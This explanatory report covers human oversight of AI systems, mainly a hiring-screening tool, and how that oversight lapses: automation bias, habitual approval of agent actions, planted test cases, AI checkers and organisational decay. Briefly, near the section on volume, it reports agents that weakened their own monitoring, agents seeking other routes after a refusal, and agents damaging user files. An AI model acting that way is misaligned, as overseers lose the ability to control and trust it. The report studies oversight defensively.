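| Information | The whole application, the written criteria and the tool's result | Selection rates, complaints, samples of decisions and a log of updates | Test results, past incidents, costs and alternatives |
| Skill | Judging an applicant unaided | Telling a real change from chance | Weighing harm to applicants against hours saved |
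| Time | About 50 hours a month for 500 applications | A few hours a month, and more after an alarm | A few days a year |
| Authority | To reverse one decision | To suspend the tool | To withdraw it or change its purpose |

Each form of oversight catches faults that the others miss. A recruiter reading one application at a time can spot a misread diploma that the analyst would miss, but can't see a ratio of 0.70, which the analyst can.

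Overseers also need to be able to disagree with the system without being punished for it. If the employer judges recruiters by how quickly they fill jobs, each override slows them down and may lead to an awkward conversation, while accepting a wrong rejection has no consequences for them because nobody finds out. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to stop a system, but that power is of little use if their manager resents them for using it.

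### Why oversight weakens

The best-known reason human oversight fails is automation bias, or trusting the machine too readily. The most relevant experiment for hiring shows that this is only part of the problem. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports on a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 other people acted as applicants, adding up numbers against the clock and deciding how much of a loan to repay. Each professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well.

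Some professionals decided alone, while others saw grades from either a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality or a "fair" AI that did not. The researchers told those who saw grades which AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. When deciding alone, professionals somewhat favoured women, but with the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

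Yet the professionals did not follow either AI blindly. Even when an AI's overall grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the overseers were averse to the algorithm and overruled it partly to suit their own preferences. This can harm applicants in two ways, since an overseer may accept a biased recommendation in one case and add their own bias in the next. Each person made only 12 choices, so the experiment can't show whether people get worse at oversight over time. In another experiment, described in The Parliament Magazine, people worked with an algorithm over several rounds and did not learn to disregard its poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how it worked.

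People also miss more when there is little to find. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, discuss this "target prevalence effect" in airport security, where real bombs and guns hardly ever appear. The effect makes an accurate tool harder to oversee than an inaccurate one. If 1% of the screening tool's rejections are wrong, a recruiter who reads all 406 in a month will come across about four mistakes, and may read a hundred correct rejections between one mistake and the next.

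A heavy workload can make people stop reviewing an AI agent's actions. The 2026 paper *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging their users' files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests in one session. In 31 cases, some of them also among the 80, the request did not show what would happen. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The paper covers only sessions that went wrong, so it can't show how much automatic approval raises the risk.

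People who oversee an AI may lose the skill they need to disagree with it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

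AI may not have caused the fall. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first, and a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) suggests that the extra work could have caused the decline. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 patients at a Japanese hospital over three years and found that detection without AI held steady.

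In the Japanese results, doctors working without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those working with it. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about those results, suggests that the AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. If so, an overseer's overall score could stay steady while they miss more of the most serious cases.

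Approval can also become a habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over seven months as they carried out 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over this period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

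Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because a reviewer with good reason to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. The drop in comments is weak evidence of habit. Reviewers comment mainly when they find something wrong, so better code would also attract fewer comments, and the code may have improved because all the main agents were updated during the study. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality, so nobody can tell how much of the extra approval was deserved.

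Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets similar behaviour more hopefully. New users of Claude Code let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for fairly new users. (A turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed.

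This is plausible, since someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt. But the figures don't show whether users caught the actions that mattered. Users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

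### Measuring an overseer's work

The employer can't tell from the outside whether a recruiter is paying attention. The easiest thing to measure is the override rate, the share of the tool's recommendations that reviewers reject or change, but it proves very little by itself. A low rate may mean that the tool is good or that reviewers have stopped reading, while a high rate may mean that the tool is bad or that reviewers are replacing its sound recommendations with their own prejudices.

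A steady override rate can hide a serious decline in both an AI tool and the people who review its decisions. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 400 applicants a month, 20 of them wrongly. Recruiters catch 60% of the mistakes, so they overturn 12 rejections, or 3%. A year later, an update has doubled the number of wrong rejections to 40, and tired recruiters catch only 30% of them. They still overturn 12 of 400 rejections, so the rate is still 3%, but the number of people wrongly turned away each month has risen from 8 to 28.

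The override rate is more useful when the employer breaks it down. Given what Gaudeul and colleagues found, the analyst should compare overrides for group A and group B and have someone reread a few of them. A sudden change is also worth investigating, though it could have several causes.

Time per decision can show that a reviewer isn't reading. If an application takes about six minutes to judge and the log shows decisions every 20 seconds, nobody has read the applications. Longer times don't prove that the reviewer is reading. In the study by Yu and colleagues, comments fell while the typical delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because submissions were waiting in a queue. The employer should therefore record how long the application was open on the recruiter's screen, although the recruiter may have been away for some of that time.

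A second reviewer gives a better check, provided they see neither the first reviewer's decision nor the tool's. The percentage of cases on which the two agree can mislead, however. If each accepts 97% of the tool's rejections, they would agree on about 94% of cases even if both were choosing at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. At 94% agreement, these two reviewers would have a kappa of about zero. A high kappa doesn't mean they are right, because two recruiters with the same training may miss the same problems.

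### Planted test cases

None of these measures shows how many mistakes the reviewers miss. Someone has to know the right answers in advance to measure that. Airports have tested their screeners this way for decades by planting fake threats in passengers' luggage.

The technique is called threat image projection. As screeners look at X-rays of real bags, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to between 1% and 4% of them. When screeners see something suspicious, they press a button and learn at once whether it was a planted image. This measures their performance, gives them feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and makes threats appear more often, which should help keep them alert. EU rules set a minimum catch rate. At many airports, screeners who fall below it must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How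 Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on planted images with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The data covered 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, and nearly 1,200 covert tests. Screeners who caught more planted images were also more likely to catch the real items. An earlier study by other researchers had found such a link in one set of data but not in another, so this result is useful support for a practice that airports had long accepted without clear evidence.

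An individual screener's score means little unless it is based on many planted images. Buser and colleagues measure the scores' reliability, which is the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in ability rather than luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, as long as the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than one in ten. For decisions with consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, they cite a recommended minimum of 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. By the formula they use, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images and reaching 0.9 about 390.

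The fakes also have to be convincing, or screeners could learn to look for signs of a fake instead of a weapon. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common among threats added to loose items in a tray (65%) than among those added to a bag (8%).

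The employer could plant applications in the same way. Someone takes an old application that two experienced recruiters agreed should lead to an interview, changes the personal details, marks it as rejected by the tool and adds it to the month's real rejections. The planted cases should cover different kinds of mistake, including a misread diploma and a penalty for a career break. The employer has to remove them before the letters go out and the analyst does the monthly count.

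With 25 planted cases a month, a measured catch rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 79%. Planting 120 fake applications a month would reduce the margin to about 9 points, but they would take recruiters 12 hours to read and make up nearly a quarter of the pile. Pooling five months of 25 cases gives almost the same precision with much less work each month.

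The monthly result can still reveal a large drop in the catch rate. If recruiters normally catch 60%, they will catch nine or fewer out of 25 by chance only about once in 75 months. If their true rate has fallen to 30%, they will catch nine or fewer in about four months out of five. Nine or fewer would therefore be a reasonable threshold for an alarm.

These numbers are better suited to judging the arrangement than to judging a person. Three recruiters who share 25 cases a month would get about eight each, so each would need a year to reach the 100 that gave airports a first indication. By then the employer should have replaced some of the cases, as the airport did with at least 10% of its images every year.

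Counting only the mistakes that recruiters catch would reward anyone who overturns everything. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* distinguishes four outcomes of an inspection, depending on whether a threat is present and whether the screener reports one. The employer also needs to count false alarms, where a recruiter overturns a correct rejection, so it should also plant some applications that the tool would be right to reject. A recruiter who overturns 60% of the wrong rejections is exercising judgement if they overturn only 5% of the right ones, but is guessing if they overturn 60% of those too.

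### Which remedies are worth the effort

Recruiters can record their own judgement before they see the tool's, so that its answer doesn't influence theirs and the two can be compared cleanly. Doing this for every application would take the full 50 hours a month and leave little reason to have the tool, but doing it for a random 50 applications takes five hours. The employer still has to compare recruiters' decisions by group, because this method doesn't address their own preferences. The evidence for techniques that force people to think for themselves is unsettled, and Budzyń and colleagues list them as something future studies could test.

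Sampling by risk lets reviewers spend their time on the cases where mistakes are most likely or most harmful. The employer could pick applications that scored just below the cut-off, came in an unusual format or got a different result when the tool ran twice. It should also include some random ones, because a sample chosen by known risks will miss faults nobody has thought of. With six hours a month, a recruiter could read 40 risky rejections and 20 random ones. For AI agents, an obvious way to sort actions by risk is by whether they can be undone. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of its models' actions through its public interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that approval requests show users whether they could recover from a mistake.

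Rotation limits how long anyone has to concentrate. Under EU rules quoted by CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation security research, baggage screeners should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then stop for at least ten. A recruiter who reads 400 rejections in two days is working far outside those limits, although reviewing applications is a different task from reading X-rays. Spreading the reviews over the month would add no work. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals, but tested neither idea. One drawback of rotating reviewers is that a newcomer may not know what a normal result looks like.

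The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that practice without the AI, the usual remedy for loss of skill, is enough. After the AI arrived, the doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, and their detection rate in those procedures fell. If the AI did cause the fall, regular unaided work did not prevent it. Practice may help only if it comes with feedback. The employer could have each recruiter screen 20 applications by hand every month and then compare the results with a colleague's. This would also keep the recruiters ready to take over if the head of recruitment suspends the tool.

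The most useful remedy may be authority to stop the system, since catching a fault achieves little if the system keeps running. Someone who is at work when the alarm comes has to hold that authority, and they need a written rule for when to use it. Without such a rule, the overseer has to justify an interruption to colleagues who want the work to continue. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. With a rule such as "suspend the tool if the three-month ratio is below 0.8", the overseer can stop the system as an ordinary part of the job rather than as a personal objection.

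### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. The evidence he reviewed suggested that people mostly can't. They defer to bad advice, and when they override an algorithm they often make the decision worse.

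Green also argues that a government agency can make a doubtful algorithm seem acceptable, without improving it, by promising that a human will check every decision. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer, who had the least control over its design. Green later told the Financial Times that these reviewers have many cases and a tight schedule, as Hindi (2025) reports for the University of Michigan.

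This could happen at the employer. Suppose the provider ships a faulty update, managers give a recruiter two hours to check 400 rejections, and the recruiter misses a mistaken one. If that rejection ends up in court, the recruiter will be on record as having approved it.

The article in The Parliament Magazine argues that oversight sometimes works, pointing to child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm and to drivers who took over from self-driving cars in time. It accepts that oversight fails in many other uses. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, concludes that organisations should test human oversight like any other safeguard. Nobody should rely on oversight if tests show that it doesn't prevent harm or makes it worse.

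This has much in common with Green's position. He wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before it uses the algorithm. He does not want to keep the algorithm and remove the people. They still disagree about the order, since Walter would test the overseer of a system that somebody has decided to use, while Green would first ask whether anyone should use it. At the employer, senior managers should answer that question. A private company has no voters to consult, but it could show the evidence to its workers' representatives.

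Planted cases address Green's first argument better than his second. They can show that oversight doesn't work, but they also create a record of each recruiter's failures, which a company could use to shift blame more easily. The employer can guard against this by reporting catch rates for the team rather than for each recruiter, and by starting every incident review with the workload, the information on the screen and the provider's update. If recruiters catch 30% of planted mistakes when they have 20 seconds per application, most of the responsibility lies with the manager who set that pace.

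### When nobody can read it all

Some systems produce far more than people can check. Reviewing the 91,000 AI interviews from micro1's busiest week at six minutes each would occupy about 230 people full-time for a week. Agents are also harder to oversee because their work consists of many small steps. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of the actions its models took on very simple tasks but only 67% of those on highly complex ones, and it regards both figures as upper bounds.

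Checking the finished product isn't enough. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that the effects of a coding agent's actions may never appear in the code it delivers. An agent could deliver a perfect program after copying a password file somewhere it shouldn't.

AI companies have responded by using software to check the software. Claude Code has an automatic mode, introduced partly to spare users constant requests. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Addy Osmani describes Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex that passes final approval of borderline actions to a separate reviewer agent. A checker like this reads every action and doesn't get bored. It can also take far more planted tests than a person can. The employer or its provider could run 1,000 of them in an afternoon, enough to measure a 90% catch rate to within about two percentage points.

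A checker still leaves people with a difficult job. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and the checker catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Each day it will raise about 109 alerts, only nine of them real, and one harmful action will get through unseen. The person who reads the alerts is again looking for something rare, and may start dismissing them out of habit.

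A checker may also miss the same things as the system it checks, especially if both run on the same model. Suppose one checker misses 10% of harmful actions and a second misses 40%. Together they miss 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% if the second misses everything the first does, which is no better than using the first alone. Planted tests can measure this overlap, but only for the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant.

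*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that an agent can stay within its permissions and still go beyond its task, and that agents are designed to look for another route when a user refuses a request. A checker that judges one action at a time may approve every step of that route. OpenAI has disclosed cases in which its agents weakened the monitoring itself, so the checker's settings need to be kept where the agent can't access them.

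Anthropic argues from its data that regulators should not require a human to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wants them to focus instead on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in less friction, but the evidence on habitual approval supports it on this point. However, a company can much more easily claim that people are in a position to intervene than that a named person approved each action. A regulator that accepted the looser standard would need to ask for proof, such as how often people caught planted cases and how long they took to stop the system in a drill.

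When a system acts fast, people have to do much of their work before it runs. They decide what the agent may access, how much it may do in an hour and which actions must wait. If the employer's agent books interviews and sends rejections, it could book interviews immediately, since a recruiter can cancel them, but hold every rejection until the next working day. The delay has very little effect on applicants, and it gives the checker time to compare the whole day's rejections by group and the head of recruitment a chance to stop the letters before they go out.

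## Why do these processes lapse after launch, and what keeps them going?

Even attentive reviewers need their organisation to keep giving them time and cases to review. The employer in the example could launch its screening tool with a monthly count, a manager who can suspend the tool and a list of emergency contacts. Two years later, all three safeguards could have lapsed without anyone deciding to drop them.

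Rao and colleagues, working for NIST, asked people who work on monitoring what hinders it. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. They report a total attendance of more than 250, but their figures for each workshop (33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 people at a larger event) add up to 216.

Participants said that developers are under pressure to move fast, and that customers may not see monitoring as a feature worth paying for. Monitoring an AI agent through a long task is expensive, and a human reviewer adds to the cost. Organisations struggle to hire people who know what to measure, and those without them may overestimate what they can see. Paperwork also discourages the work. One participant described waiting months for permission to run a field study that was exempt from human-subjects research rules. Companies also have little incentive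 to share incidents, and some have good reason to hide them.

The participants did not agree on who should monitor a system, who should repair it, or how often anyone should check it. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Another wanted to know who could act on a problem once someone had found it.

Rao and colleagues took these practitioners' views from notes and shared documents, and the views don't measure how common each barrier is. People who attend a workshop on monitoring probably care about it more than most, so organisations that never started monitoring may have other reasons for not doing so.

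### How a process stops

A company usually budgets to buy, test and install a tool. At launch the project ends and its team moves on to other work. The monthly count then falls to a department that never budgeted for it, and it is easy to skip in a busy month because no applicant or recruiter will notice.

Staff also leave. Suppose the employer's process depends on the analyst, the head of recruitment and one contact at the provider, and each has a one-in-five chance of changing jobs each year. The chance that all three are still there after two years is about 26%. A successor may inherit the spreadsheet without learning what to do when the ratio is low.

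People pay less attention to alarms that seldom lead to any change. An analyst who has investigated several false alarms may stop reporting low ratios. Participants in the NIST workshops described a related problem, which is that staff often don't know what the plan is when a monitor detects something odd.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of how people get used to warning signs in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a seal in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had found seals damaged by hot gas after earlier flights. The design allowed for no such damage, but each time they analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. The damage they had accepted then became part of the standard for judging later flights. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account,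 most of the people involved were following the rules, so telling them to do so would have changed little.

The same thing could happen to the employer's ratio. If the analyst compares each quarter only with the one before, and treats a fall of 0.05 as ordinary variation, the ratio can slide from 1.0 to 0.70 in six quarters without an alarm. With a fixed minimum of 0.8, the analyst would notice the slide in the fifth quarter, unless someone had lowered the minimum by then.

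An organisation can keep a written policy after it has stopped following it, for reasons John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in a 1977 article, *Institutionalized Organizations*. Organisations adopt many formal structures, such as departments and procedures, because outsiders expect to see them, whether or not they help with the work. When a procedure gets in the way of the work, the organisation keeps it on paper, works differently, and avoids looking closely at the difference. The employer's customers and job applicants can read its policy on AI bias but can't see the monthly counts, so the employer keeps the benefit of the policy even if it stops counting, as long as nobody asks for the counts.

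Neither work is about AI, and neither shows how often AI monitoring lapses for these reasons, but they do suggest where to look. An inspector needs to check more than the written policy to find the lapse Meyer and Rowan describe, and to compare this year with more than just last year to find the one Vaughan describes.

### What buyers and suppliers can each see

Monitoring is harder to sustain when two or three companies each hold part of the information.

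| | Employer | Provider of the tool | Company that supplies the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applied, and who got the job | Sees it | Sees what the employer shares | Doesn't see it |
| Results at other employers | Doesn't see them | Sees some or all | Doesn't see them |
| Changes to the tool | Learns of them if the provider gives notice | Makes them | Doesn't see them |
| Changes to the underlying model | Rarely hears of them | Learns of them if its supplier gives notice | Makes them |

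Nobody tests for bias if the employer and the provider each assume that the other does it. Both assumptions are reasonable, since the provider built the tool and the employer has the applicants.

Seeing only a system's output can make a fault much harder to find. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to find a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. An employer is in a similar position. It can establish that group B's selection rate has fallen, but it may never learn why.

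The companies can't always solve this by sharing everything. Activity logs may contain legally protected personal data, and a provider may have promised its business customers not to pass their data on. Vendors can also add features faster than their customers can check them. Some use appears in neither the employer's logs nor the provider's, such as when a recruiter pastes résumés into a chatbot on a personal account.

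A sensible division of the work would give each task to whoever has the information for it. The provider should test every version before release, pool its customers' results and announce changes. The employer should count outcomes, because only it has all of them, and send the totals to the provider. The hospital surveys suggest how much of their share buyers actually do.

### Do hospitals check the models they buy?

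Most US hospitals use predictive models, for example to estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) analysed the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey and found that 78% of hospitals with such models got at least some of them from their electronic records supplier. The association also asked hospitals whether they had tested their models on their own data, because a model that worked elsewhere may do worse on a particular hospital's patients.

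*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* uses the same survey to compare two years. The table shows the share of hospitals that had checked all or most of their models.

| Type of check | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Bias | 45% | 56.9% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | Not asked | 58.1% |

Everson and colleagues include hospitals whose models are not built into the records system, and their 2024 figures are somewhat lower: 66% for accuracy, 53% for bias and 53% for checks after launch. About 47% of hospitals did all three for most or all of their models, and 33% did none of the three for most of their models.

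Hospitals with more money and expertise were more likely to evaluate their models than poorer hospitals or those that relied on outside developers, according to the University of Minnesota's summary of a study of the 2023 survey. The gap was still wide in the 2024 survey, when 76% of hospitals that belonged to a larger group checked all or most models for accuracy and 62% for bias, compared with 41% and 31% of independent hospitals. Hospitals that buy models may do so because they have no staff who can build them, which also leaves them without people who can test them.

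Responsibility was also unclear at many hospitals. About a fifth answered "don't know" when asked about tests for bias. Three-quarters named more than one body as accountable for evaluating models. Sharing accountability may be wise, since doctors and statisticians notice different faults, but it may also lead each body to leave the work to another, and the survey doesn't show which is the case.

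These figures probably overstate how much recurring work hospitals do. About half of the hospitals responded, and one person answered for each. A hospital that tested a model once, years ago, could truthfully report that it had evaluated it. Even for the question about checks after launch, a single evaluation was enough to answer yes.

Meanwhile, hospitals have adopted newer tools very quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% used generative AI in 2025, more than double the 2024 share. Its most common use is drafting notes from a recording of the patient's visit. Of the hospitals using generative AI, 85% had tools from third-party developers. Even among hospitals that did none of the three checks on most of their predictive models, 28% were already using generative AI in 2024.

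### The US government's deadline

US federal agencies have had a stronger reason to keep checking, because they are supposed to switch off systems that don't meet the rules in M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Under the memorandum, a use of AI is high-impact if the output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, even if a human oversees the decision. Access to employment is one of its examples, so the memorandum would probably apply to a federal agency that used the screening tool.

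For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before launch
- complete an impact assessment, with a schedule for repeating it, a review by someone who did not work on the system, and the signature of the official who accepts the risk
- monitor the live system for harm and for changes in the system, its data or its context
- train and assess the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
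- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate.

The memorandum does not set a frequency for the monitoring. It gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices, and required them to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply.

Agencies have two ways to keep using a system without meeting every requirement. A small, short pilot is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The officer can also waive a requirement after determining in writing that meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate that decision, must report it to the White House budget office within 30 days, and must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. The National Law Review reports that the National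 Archives has promised to grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

Around the deadline, a news site asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very uneven results:

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance for its one high-impact use, and said it had paused or ended anything that fell short |
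| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the required fields for 90 live high-impact uses, and withdrew or retired four others |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory listed the monitoring plan as unfinished and the independent review as not done |
| State | Retired one use, and listed no appeal process for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact, and had not met every requirement for the other |
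| Energy | Reclassified both of its live high-impact uses |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Posted no updated inventory and did not reply |

The Commerce Department, NIST's parent department, was one of the five that did not reply. Homeland Security, which uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by matching photographs of them against a database, had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. But agencies had known about the deadline for a year, and about broadly similar requirements under the previous administration since March 2024.

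The threat of a shutdown did some good, because several agencies withdrew systems. It also gave agencies a reason to reclassify systems, which takes a written determination, whereas compliance takes tests, reviews and an appeal process. Some of the reclassifications may be right. The two uses that Energy reclassified were versions of Copilot, Microsoft's general office assistant, and an assistant that tidies up emails is unlikely to be a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. The memorandum requires agencies to publish a summary of their reasons, which lets outsiders judge individual cases.

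FedScoop found only one waiver clearly in use. The Department of Energy had waived independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it had listed the tool as not high-impact. The small number of waivers could mean that agencies found the rules workable, or that they found reclassification easier. These results date from the weeks around the deadline, and some agencies may have caught up since.

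Smaller agencies may find compliance hardest, as poorer hospitals do. The Federation of American Scientists warns that agencies now have to build many of the systems they need to comply themselves, and that underfunded agencies may be the ones running the tools that most affect poor communities.

### The chat tools at Veterans Affairs

Veterans Affairs (VA), which looked like one of the more diligent agencies in April, did not include two general-purpose chat tools among its 90 high-impact AI uses. It had approved both tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for work with patients' information. The department's inspector general, an independent watchdog, had already warned about them in January in *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to MeriTalk, the warning described AI management in the department's health service as "an informal collaboration"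 between two officials.

VA OIG published its full findings in June in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). The department could not measure how widely clinicians used the tools. Staff had shared 135 prompts, or reusable instructions, through an internal app, and 79 of them were clinical, mostly for drafting notes about patients. The department was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, a separate product that drafts such notes from a recording of the visit. It had classified the scribe as high-impact and applied testing, monitoring and human oversight to it. Clinicians could do much the same job with the chat tools, which had none of these safeguards.

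Department leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine and stressed that users were responsible for how they used them. VA OIG rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can go into a medical record. It cited a study of AI-written clinical notes that found a 1.5% rate of invented content, 44% of it serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

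The department would have had trouble noticing such an error. VA OIG searched its patient safety system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. If AI had contributed to one in 10,000 of the reported events, there would be 18 cases a year. But the form had no category for AI, staff might file a case under the patient's injury instead, and nothing in a medical record showed whether a chat tool had helped write it. The search is therefore weak evidence that the tools harmed no one.

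The department's patient safety centre asked in 2025 for AI to be added to the form's list of causes, but got no decision. Its attempt to work with the officials in charge of AI led to only one meeting. After the inspector general's first warning in January 2026, those officials gave the centre a seat on an AI committee, and the department began planning a new category on the form. The department accepted two of the inspector general's three recommendations outright and the third in principle. Its target date for all three is April 2027, 15 months after the first warning, and clinicians were already using the tools.

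This was partly a result of M-25-21 itself, which tells agencies to remove needless bureaucracy as well as manage risk. One of the department's AI leaders described the guidance as pushing risk management down to "the lowest reasonable level". That is a fair reading of one part of the memorandum, but some of the work has to happen at a higher level, because a nurse with a chat window can't test the tool on a thousand patients or find out whether colleagues have seen the same mistake.

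The employer could make the same error by monitoring the screening tool closely while recruiters use an ordinary chat assistant to summarise applications. The register of AI systems should therefore list what staff use AI for, and someone should ask recruiters about this every few months.

### OpenAI's Preparedness team

A reorganisation can also interrupt oversight. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping with biological or cyber attacks, and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed the team at the end of July, shortly after the Hugging Face breach. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) covers the report and OpenAI's reply.

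By that account, the company gave each area of risk to a senior person in an existing team and called the change streamlining ahead of a stock market listing. The head of Preparedness moved to work on AI that improves itself after about five months in the job. On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. Both sides agree that senior staff now lead the work by subject, but they disagree on whether the team still exists.

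There is a good argument for the new arrangement, because specialists who sit with the engineers learn of problems sooner, and a central team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them. Someone at OpenAI could also still delay a release, as the company did in early August when a model's cyber abilities reached its critical threshold. But risks don't always fit one subject, and warnings can get lost between teams, as they did before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI needs one person who receives warnings from every area and can halt a model. In its reply, the company said that the leaders report to Jain, but did not explain whether she can stop a release on her own.

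### What keeps a process going

Each cause of lapse has a fairly obvious remedy. The last column shows what the employer could do.

| Cause | Remedy | At the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Project money ends at launch | Approve the running costs together with the purchase | Budget staff time for checks every month |
| Nobody owns the live system, or the owner leaves | Name an owner and a deputy | The head of recruitment owns the tool, and must hand over open alarms before leaving |
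| Staff ignore alarms or don't know what to do | Write down the response, and hold drills | Send an invented low ratio through the process every quarter |
| Unusual results come to seem normal | Let the approval expire | The tool stops each March unless a senior manager renews it |
| Policy separates from practice | Report records to the board | Directors see all twelve monthly ratios, including any gaps |
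| Buyer and supplier each see half | Put updates and data into the contract | The provider gives notice of updates and shares pooled results |
| Nobody can stop the tool | Give someone that authority | The head of recruitment can suspend it without asking |

The evidence for these remedies is thinner than the case for them, and it comes mostly from places that lacked them.

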